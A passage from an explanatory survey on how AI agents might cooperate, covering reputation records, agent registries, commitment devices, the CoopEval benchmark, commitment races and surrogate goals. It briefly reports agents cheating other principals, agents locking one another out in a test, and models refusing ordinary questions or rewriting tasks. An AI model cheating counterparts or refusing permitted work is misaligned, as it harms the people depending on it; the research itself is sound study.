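But copying can also spread a bad reputation from one agent to others. If Bob's agent cheats Alice, she may have less trust in other agents that run on the same model. This can be reasonable, since Anthropic found that agents built on one model tend to make the same bad decisions. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) compares this to common-mode failure in engineering, where backup parts fail together because they share a defect.

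Suppose 1,000 principals use agents built on the same model, and if any of those agents defects, everyone outside the group defects against all of them for one round. The principal whose agent defected gains 1 and then loses 1, while the other 999 lose 1 each. The principals therefore have little reason to protect the model's reputation. The developer has a strong reason to protect it, because it could lose all of them as customers, so it might train the model to refuse instructions to cheat.

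Collective punishment is less useful if the betrayal came from Bob's instructions, which the developer may not control. The punishment then falls mostly on principals who did nothing wrong, and these principals have less reason to behave well if others will distrust their agents anyway.

### Whose record should it be?

A reputation record is most useful when it is attached to whatever determined the behaviour, and when a bad record harms someone who can change that behaviour. No single choice of what to attach the record to meets both conditions in every case.

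A record for each instance, meaning one running copy with its own memory and history, suits a long-lived agent that has learned a particular job, but it is the easiest record to abandon. A record for the model is better for tracking habits that come from training, such as a tendency to defect, and it survives a change of account. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that a digital fingerprint of the model can group agents from the same release but can't tell them apart. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* adds that a model trained to behave one way when writing code and another when criticising it may be better thought of as two agents. Good conduct in one kind of work would then be weak evidence of good conduct in the other.

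The developer's record persists through updates, and it is a good place to count failures that better training or testing would have prevented. Fraud and broken promises are usually best recorded against the principal, who gives the instructions, keeps the profits and can pay damages.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean the link from an AI's action to a responsible human. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which picks out AI agents with stable goals so that penalties can influence the agents themselves. The law similarly punishes employees as well as employers, because an employer can't foresee or prevent every crime by an employee.

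Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold money and computing power, and every official act would need its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources or expose it to lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the company a coherent agent, but it would work only if the AIs planned far enough ahead to care about losing resources. Owners could also close an A-corp with a bad record and open another, unless the record followed them.

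### Registries and payments

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described identity systems for agents as early-stage. Since then, many organisations have built them. The most open is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and reviewing agents on public blockchains, which went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Agents can pay one another through x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025. A proposed standard, ERC-8183, would hold a payment until an evaluator approved the work.

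Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every ERC-8004 registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Share with a valid file and a live service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Reviewers who appeared to be coordinated false names** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
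| **Rated agents with no valid reviews once those were removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Typical cost of posting a review** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, a thousand false reviews cost about $55 on Ethereum and less than $3 on Base. The registry bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but it identifies owners only by blockchain address, and anyone can create more addresses. Owners can also transfer a registration, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

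Two later designs try to make false names less useful. *Anduin* (2026) bases ratings on completed payments and tries to make it expensive for a principal to raise a rating by paying itself in a loop. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much an agent will risk on a stranger, based on how much trust honest agents have extended to the stranger's part of the network. Adding false names there doesn't raise the limit.

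Other systems focus on who is behind an agent. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) took on the Agent Name Service, which verifies agents with the domain names and certificates that websites already use. This can show that an agent belongs to a particular company's domain, but it gives less protection against an unknown seller, who can buy a new domain for a few dollars. In June, China released seven national standards that cover how agents identify and find one another (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). *AI Identity* (2026) surveyed the field in April and found no US federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard anywhere that covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent.

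### The privacy objection

Tying every agent to a named person would make a bad record hard to escape, but it would also expose a lot about that person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal much more than a list of visited airline websites would. Services that could match identifiers with one another could combine such details from every part of a person's life. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that attackers could also steal agents' identifiers or use them to target particular users.

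Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to keep records without real names. Each person gets one permanent pseudonym for each market or forum. To get one, Alice writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. An issuer checks that she hasn't asked before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. Alice can then prove that her pseudonym is valid, but the issuer doesn't know what it is. Cryptography can do the same thing electronically. If all of Alice's agents in a market had to use her one pseudonym, she couldn't shed a bad record or vote twice.

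The issuer still needs to know that Alice is a real person who hasn't already registered, a problem known as proof of personhood. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. Such checks can't stop people from selling or lending their pseudonyms.

China has designed a different compromise, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Some of its builders describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). The Ministry of Public Security knows a person's identity but not which agents are theirs. Another agency, the State Information Center, can link an agent to a coded reference but doesn't know whom the reference identifies. Businesses see neither the identity nor the reference, and only a legal authority that compels both agencies can identify the principal. He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that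 nothing technical prevents a state from misusing this power.

Under the Chinese design, a victim of fraud could eventually find someone to sue, but businesses presumably couldn't tell whether two agents had the same owner. Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms would show that two agents had the same owner without identifying the owner. That may be enough for a market in small services, where exclusion is a sufficient penalty. It would help little if an agent stole someone's savings, because, as He and colleagues point out, damage to the thief's reputation doesn't compensate the victim.

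## Can AI agents bind themselves to cooperate?

Reputation deters cheating only through later penalties, which a cheater avoids by not coming back. A commitment prevents cheating or penalizes it immediately, so it can work between agents that have no history and will never meet again.

A player's commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that the player will keep it, even when breaking it would be more beneficial. Thomas Schelling showed in the 1950s that bargainers can gain by giving up options to make their commitments credible. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitments to a 1956 article by Schelling, which argued that a player who wants to make a threat "must commit himself to a conditional choice". *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of course notes, says that others must be able to observe the commitment and that the player must be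 unable to reverse it.

People and firms already bind themselves in many ways. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) mentions money-back guarantees, advertised prices, promises to match any competitor's price, and lawyers acting on instructions that their clients can't take back. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts leave some situations out and cost money to enforce, and that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. A firm may accept these drawbacks for a merger, but an agent that makes thousands of small deals a day can't take each broken promise to court.

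### Cheaper promises, and how to undo them

Software could make commitments easier to make. In escrow, a third party holds money until the parties have met agreed conditions. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that does this automatically, under rules the parties normally can't change afterwards.

| Method | Why the promise holds | Who could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own code** | The program carries out the condition as written | Anyone who can replace the program or its prompt |
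| **Escrow** | A third party holds the money | The third party |
| **Smart contract** | A program holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules | Anyone who can upgrade the program or feed it false facts |
| **Secure hardware** | The processor runs only approved software | The machine's owner, by switching it off, or a successful attacker |
| **Delegation to a fixed agent** | The principal can't give the agent new instructions | Whoever supplies or hosts the agent |

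The main weakness is that an agent's promise may not bind the people who control the agent. Suppose Alice's agent promises to cooperate if Bob's does, and Bob's agent then cooperates. Alice gains 1 by defecting if she can retrain her agent, change its prompt, or shut it down and act herself. *Conditional Recall* lists changes made after inspection as one obstacle for agents that rely on reading each other's code. Hardware attestation can show Bob which program is running now, but it doesn't stop Alice from replacing it later.

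Bob doesn't need to be certain, though. If Alice can override her agent with probability r, Bob averages 2(1 − r) by cooperating and gets 1 by defecting, so he should cooperate when r is below 1/2. A promise that must last a second is also safer than one that must last a year, because Alice has less time to interfere.

Alice could instead place a bond in escrow. Any bond above 1 removes the gain from retraining her agent to defect. The escrow rules should treat an agent that fails to act as a defector, or Alice could keep her bond by shutting hers down. As with other bonds, somebody has to judge what the agents did. A smart contract can check whether a payment arrived on its own blockchain, but it can't verify that a research report was honest.

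Alice could also give up all control of her agent, which would make its promises more credible. But she could not then correct it if it misbehaved. A deposit is the safer choice when it is large enough to deter cheating.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Conditional promises can go wrong even if everyone means to keep them. Suppose each of the two charitable funds promises to fight global warming instead of cleaning its own town's streets, but only if the other does the same. Both funds keep their promises if both fight global warming, and also if neither does, as with programs that copy each other. Other pairs of promises cannot both be kept. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by 50 dollars, so each shop's price would have to be 50 dollars below the other's.

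Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of the other's action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can hire flexible or tough lawyers, and a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The funds could do the same with a written pledge. A fund that signs will give to fighting global warming if the other fund has signed the same pledge, and will otherwise clean its own streets. The table shows the first fund's payoff from each choice, using the numbers from the original example.

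| First fund's choice | Other fund signs | Other fund gives without signing | Other fund cleans its streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signs the pledge** | 40,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| **Gives to global warming without signing** | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| **Cleans its streets** | 30,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

Signing is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other fund signs. It is therefore an equilibrium for both funds to sign, although it is still an equilibrium for both to clean their streets.

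A smart contract would suit this case well. Each fund would deposit its $10,000. If both deposits arrived by a deadline, the contract would send them to a climate charity. Otherwise, it would return any deposit it had received. Neither fund could then break its promise by changing its agent, and nobody would have to judge what the agents had done.

Kalai and colleagues generalise this in their commitment folk theorem. They prove that any two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of commitment devices that can support in equilibrium any outcome the players could produce by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can play the original game without committing.

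This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem about program equilibrium, which covers only outcomes that players can produce by randomising independently. Suppose Alice and Bob want something that only one of them can have. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. When they randomise independently, the best equal outcome is for each to fight with probability 5/8, and each then averages 3.125. If they tossed a coin to decide who gives way, each would average 5.

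They can toss this coin without trusting anyone. Each writes 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope, and Alice wins if the numbers match. If either player chooses at random, the chance of a match is 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither can rig the result. Cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each player encodes this choice by publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else can tell which until the player reveals the factors. The loser of the toss would rather fight and get 2 than give way and get nothing, so the agreement has to bind both players before they learn the result.

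The theorem leaves players with very many equilibria to choose from. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with an unlimited stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. They think the two would usually do so if they could talk first. Talk alone can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help players settle on the same contract when binding contracts are available.

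Commitments can convey information even when players can't talk. In another of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be at Alice's home, at Bob's home or at a third place, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Each knows only whether it is at their own home. Without commitments, they can succeed at most two times in three. With commitments, each can send either a stubborn agent, which stays at home, or a flexible one. The flexible agent goes to the other player's home if the other agent is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player sends the stubborn agent only when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

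### Revealing a secret on condition

In many disputes, a player has private information that would help settle the matter but that the other player could exploit. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies agents that can make sharing such information conditional on the other agent having made a suitable commitment.

Their main example is a dispute over territory. One country offers another a share of the territory, and they go to war if the second refuses. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong. Suppose a weak army would win 30 per cent of the time and a strong one 70 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory by fighting. The second country would then accept 20 per cent if its army were weak, but would need at least 60 per cent if it were strong.

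If the first country thinks weak and strong are equally likely, its best offer is 20 per cent. It keeps 80 per cent if the other side is weak and fights a war worth 20 per cent to it if the other side is strong, for an average of 50. Offering 60 per cent would leave it with only 40. So if the second country is strong, the two fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

A strong country could prevent this by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, and the first country would attack it, so the strong country keeps them out. With conditional disclosure, the strong country admits inspectors only if the first country has bound itself to offer 70 per cent to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point. The first country then gets 30 per cent instead of 20, and the strong country gets 70 instead of 60.

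The condition matters only because the strong country can't prove its strength without also exposing its weak point. If it could prove its strength alone, it would, and any country that refused to do the same would show that it was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face the same problem when they can prove something about themselves only by sharing source code or all of a neural network's weights.

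DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such agents and describe a program, based on the ε-grounded FairBot, that implements the idea. Like ε-grounded FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, in this case because it sometimes reveals its secret unconditionally. They add that current systems don't have these abilities. An owner's power to change its agent is also a bigger problem here than in a single exchange, because the first country still knows about the weak point after the deal is done and has to keep its promise for as long as that knowledge is useful.

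### Disarming one step at a time

Players can also reach cooperation through a series of unconditional commitments, each giving up an option. Two countries can reduce their arsenals in stages so that neither is ever too exposed, and two companies could do the same with patents they might use against each other. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) illustrates this by adding a painful third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual payoffs for the other two actions, the example looks like this.

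| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob plays painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0.1, 0 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Alice plays painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is the best action for both players, so without disarmament each gets 1. Suppose Alice verifiably gives up defecting. If Bob keeps the option to defect and uses it, her best reply is the painful action, which leaves both with 0.5. So Bob gives up defecting too. Cooperating is now the best action for both, and each gets 2. Alice can safely go first because the painful action prevents Bob from exploiting her to get 3.

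In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, nothing protects Alice if she gives up defecting first. Deng and Conitzer propose that the players take turns lowering a limit on how often they may defect. If both defect as often as they are allowed to, each percentage point Alice takes off her limit lowers her payoff by 0.01 and raises Bob's by 0.02.

As in a repeated game, the players must not know which step will be the last. After each cut, a random draw therefore ends the process with some probability δ, and the players use whatever limits they have reached. Alice, who goes first, gains from a cut if there is at least an even chance that Bob will match it, since his cut is worth twice as much to her as hers costs. Bob's cut then has to pay for itself through Alice's next one. If every cut leaves a fraction k of the old limit, her next cut is k times as large as his, so he needs

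2k(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

With δ at 1 per cent, each player can cut the limit to 51 per cent of its previous level every time. Alice then averages 1.96 and Bob 1.99, compared with 1 each if they don't disarm.

Deng and Conitzer prove that if some feasible payoffs give both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone, this method can reach payoffs at least as good. If players can give up only whole actions, they can't reach some good outcomes, and determining which ones they can reach is NP-complete, even with three rounds of disarmament. In *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018), they instead consider players who give up resources, such as weapons, and lose every action that requires them.

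People would find it hard to prove that they will defect at most 30 per cent of the time. Conitzer and Oesterheld think such limits are more natural for AI, because developers can take turns committing lines of code that rule out certain random strategies. But others would have to check the code before the game, because a single defection doesn't reveal whether its probability was 30 per cent or 90. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) points out that if a player instead promises to give up an action, others can verify after the game whether the player kept that promise.

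### Letting language models write the rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use mechanisms like these. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a short Traveler's Dilemma, a shared-pool game for three players, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

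They compared four kinds of mechanism.

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and could see what had happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players met new partners each round and could see their partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they could also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediators.** Players could let a mediator choose for them. Its published rules specified what it would do for any number of players who delegated to it.
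- **Contracts.** Players could agree that anyone who took a certain action would pay the others or receive money from them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Bob delegates, Alice gets 2 by delegating too, but without delegating she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If Bob doesn't delegate and Alice does, the mediator defects for her, which is her best action. A simple contract works just as well. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2, Alice gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever Bob does.

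The researchers let the models find such rules themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed. This requirement matters because one-sided promises of payment can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to earlier work that Tewolde and colleagues cite. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) offers another solution, in which players promise payments in many small steps and stop if anyone fails to take the next one.

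A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switched to models with higher payoffs, but they couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
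| **Reputation, partner's history only** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, fuller history** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation under any of these mechanisms, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used each one. Reputation did badly even though no player could change its name or erase its record. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They may have had trouble interpreting long records, since they cooperated less when they saw more history. Tewolde and colleagues also suggest that a few defectors could have spoiled interactions for everyone.

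Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the shared-pool game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the money, whatever the other players did. The models found contracts harder to design for the trust game, where the two players have different roles. Mediators scored lower than contracts at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them even when it was in their interest. Selection removed much of this difference by reducing the share of weaker models.

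The contracts benefited some models much more than others, which the average does not show. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, because other models paid it. But agents can also bind themselves to bad deals. Claude scored only 0.56, mostly because of the shared-pool game, where it earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed.

### What if enforcement isn't perfect?

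The benchmark's most important assumption is perfect enforcement. Every payment arrives, every mediator follows its published rules, and no principal can change an agent after the agent has signed. In practice, a mediator could have its own interests. *Conditional Recall* cites research showing that many standard auction designs fail if the auctioneer can profit from information it receives.

As with bonds, a larger penalty can make up for some failures of enforcement. A payment of 2 deters defection if it goes through more than half the time, and a payment of 10 does so if it goes through more than a tenth of the time. But larger penalties do more harm when an enforcer wrongly punishes an honest agent, and they are useless if the defector has no money left.

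Contracts also require something transferable that both players value, such as money. Under every mechanism, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse any contract.

Repetition depends least on outside enforcement, since each player can punish a defector by defecting in the next round. Its score of 0.99 after selection is encouraging for agents that have no court, escrow or trusted mediator. But it works only if agents meet again and recognise each other.

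## Do stronger commitments make threats worse, and what can be done?

A smart contract or an unchangeable program can bind an agent to a threat as firmly as to a promise to cooperate. The usual illustration is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses these payoffs.

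| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each player does best to dare if the other swerves and to swerve if the other dares. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which only Alice dares and one in which only Bob does. In a third equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so they crash on average once in 36 games, and each gets an average payoff of about 2.67.

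Suppose Alice can lock her agent into daring and prove it to Bob. Bob then swerves, because he gets 1 instead of −9, and Alice gets 5. But Bob may be able to do the same, and each may have to decide before seeing the other's choice. If Bob locks in with probability x, Alice gets 5(1 − x) − 9x on average by locking in. If she waits, she gets 1 when Bob has locked in. When he hasn't, they play the ordinary game, which is worth about 2.67 to her in the third equilibrium.

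Locking in and waiting are equally good when x is 7/37, or about 19 per cent. If both lock in that often, they crash 5.4 per cent of the time instead of 2.8 per cent, and each averages only 2.35, so being able to commit has made both worse off. They could avoid this if one always locked in and the other always waited, but each wants to be the one who locks in.

### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could face this temptation with very high stakes. An agent that weighs only future consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets most of what it wants.

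Whether an agent commits "first" depends here on what it knows when it decides, regardless of when that is. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Similarly, a player who can simulate an opponent may do worse because the opponent in effect moves first. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns much about the other and before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.

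Even agents that only want fair treatment can end up in a war this way. In Kokotajlo's example, two agents each commit to punishing bullies, but they define bullying by different standard formulas for fair division. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 dollars and Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could gain, which is 66.67 for Alice and 33.33 for Bob. If Alice's agent punishes anyone who offers her less than 66.67, and Bob's punishes anyone who offers him less than 50, no division satisfies both.

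People make such vows too, but they seldom keep them for life. A developer could make an AI system implacable by editing its code, and others might verify the edit more easily than they could judge a person's resolve. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. By the time each has verified what the other did, both demands are permanent.

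### Possible ways out of the race

One possible remedy is a conditional commitment, in which each AI demands 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an agent known to back down invites high demands, as the Center points out, so each may still prefer to commit unconditionally.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can happen even when programs read each other's code. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and both get 0 if the assistants disagree. Suppose each principal expects the other's assistant to give up its principal's favourite slot only to an assistant that never yields. The best reply is then to send an assistant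 that never yields. Both principals do this, so the meeting never happens and both get 0.

An agent could also wait and learn more before committing, but it may then learn of a commitment it would have been better off not knowing about. The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent can resist this pressure by not simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. Agents could instead agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, during which either side can withdraw a commitment that clashes with the other's. They would have to adopt this rule before the race to commit began, and each might then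 hold out for the other to withdraw first.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that a sensible agent would make such threats unprofitable. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 dollars, and Bob considers 5 each fair. If he rejects her terms, both get nothing. If she insists on 6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. She then averages just under 5, so she gains nothing from the demand, however early she committed to it. The two also lose fairly little when they sincerely disagree about what is fair. If Alice honestly believes she deserves 5.50, Bob still accepts about 90 per cent of the time.

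Following the policy can greatly reduce a player's payoff if the other player ignores it. In Chicken, Bob would have to keep driving at least one time in seven to hold Alice's average payoff to 3 once she has locked in, and his own average would fall from 1 to about −0.43. The policy is also itself a commitment, and it protects Bob only if Alice takes it into account before she locks in.

Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general theory of decisions. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic problem remained unsolved. Kokotajlo thought that truly rational agents would probably cope, but that the agents developers build might not. The agents that locked one another out in Anthropic's test of incompatible tasks are an early example of agents failing to cope.

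### Why rational parties fight

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose Alice's country has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war with Bob's over a territory, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory by fighting. War is then worth 60 per cent of the territory to Alice and 20 per cent to Bob, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives Alice between 60 and 80 per cent to war. Fearon examined three reasons why they might still fail to agree on one.

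Each side may know its own strength better than the other side does, and may have a reason to exaggerate it. AI systems could reduce this problem if they become able to disclose secrets conditionally, as in the earlier example of a dispute over a country's hidden strength.

The sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. A country may attack a rival that is growing stronger, because the rival can't bind its future governments to a bargain made now. An AI system could remove this cause of war if it could verifiably bind its successors, but the problem remains as long as somebody can retrain or replace the system.

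Finally, the sides may be fighting over something they can't divide. Fearon considered this explanation less important, since the sides can usually compensate each other or draw lots. Software makes a fair draw easy, so the remaining difficulty is making the loser accept the result.

Even if AI removed all three causes, the countries would still have to agree on a share for Alice between 60 and 80 per cent. If Alice binds herself to take 78 per cent and Bob binds himself to take 38, each demand alone would be acceptable to the other side, but together they come to 116 per cent. The countries then fight despite having perfect information and complete power to keep their promises. Greater power to bind themselves makes a commitment race more dangerous, even though Fearon's commitment problem arises because parties have too little of that power.

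### Making conflict less costly

Principals who can't control or predict their agents' demands may still be able to change what happens when the demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that is guaranteed to leave no principal worse off, however the agents would have played without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example of two countries that both want to annex a desert containing oil.

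Each country appoints an agent to handle the dispute. The agent can demand the desert or yield it, and can do either with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without.

| | Bob: army, demand | Bob: army, yield | Bob: no army, demand | Bob: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
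| **Alice: no army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: no army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both agents raise one. They then face a version of Chicken in which war follows if both make demands. The countries trust their agents to bargain well, but have no idea how the agents will resolve this game.

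The countries can agree to tell their agents to raise no armies and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. They might do this by rewarding the agents according to the following table.

| | Bob's agent demands | Bob's agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's agent demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice's agent yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The agents face the same payoffs as before, so they should demand and yield exactly when they would have with armies. But if both demand, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, while every other outcome is worth the same as before. If each agent demands a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If the agents would never have gone to war, the countries lose nothing, so they can accept the arrangement without knowing the odds of war or who would have backed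 down.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose a dominated action, and removing such actions does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

The assumption about names is doubtful for language models. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, Claude's choices changed when the prompt expressed the same similarity score as a difference. Similarly, an agent might be cautious when the instructions describe a clash as war and bold when they describe it as a quarrel between unarmed leaders, even if the numbers are identical.

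The instructions must also be binding, and each country's must depend on the other's. If only Bob's country gave up its army, Alice's could invade and get a payoff of 5. To prevent this, each country can submit a program that plays the modified game if the other's program does the same, and otherwise demands with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium, provided the default outcome gives each principal at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it down to. The agents must also be unable to make further commitments, or they could start a race of their own.

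Similar reasoning can help anyone who sets rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares games that each have several equilibria and examines when one game is sure to turn out better than another, even though nobody can predict how people will play either.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one principal can make such a change alone. The best-known method, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, is to give the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that others threaten that goal instead of what the principal cares about.

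In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a rival, Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to persuade the agent, but burning the money does not harm Bob.

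Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob 1,000 dollars, his agent rejects 40 per cent of such demands, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses. The advertisements cost Bob an average of 400 dollars per threat without a surrogate goal and nothing with one, though he still loses the market whenever his agent gives in. Alice's chances of success and her costs stay the same. Unlike offering to pay Alice to leave him alone, using a surrogate goal doesn't require Bob to estimate how strong her position is.

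### Building surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money the same way as an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as one to spend money baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario. They also used a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. In these, the model's decisions ideally wouldn't change.

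| Method | How it works | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in decisions when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | The prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one | Much the worst | Just over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
| **Fine-tuning** | Further training teaches the model to answer threats to burn money as it answers ordinary ones | Best | About 9% |
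| **Three-step scaffolding** | Separate calls to the model detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and answer the rewritten version | Close second | 1–5% |

The scaffolding works because the call that makes the decision is not given the original threat. A model given that threat might be less likely to give in, because the threat is harmless to its principal. A fourth method, which added training for the rewriting step, also did better than prompting alone.

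Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on standard tests of ability. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse on them, apparently because Claude refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding overall because it had the fewest side effects. However, scaffolding requires the model to rewrite threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

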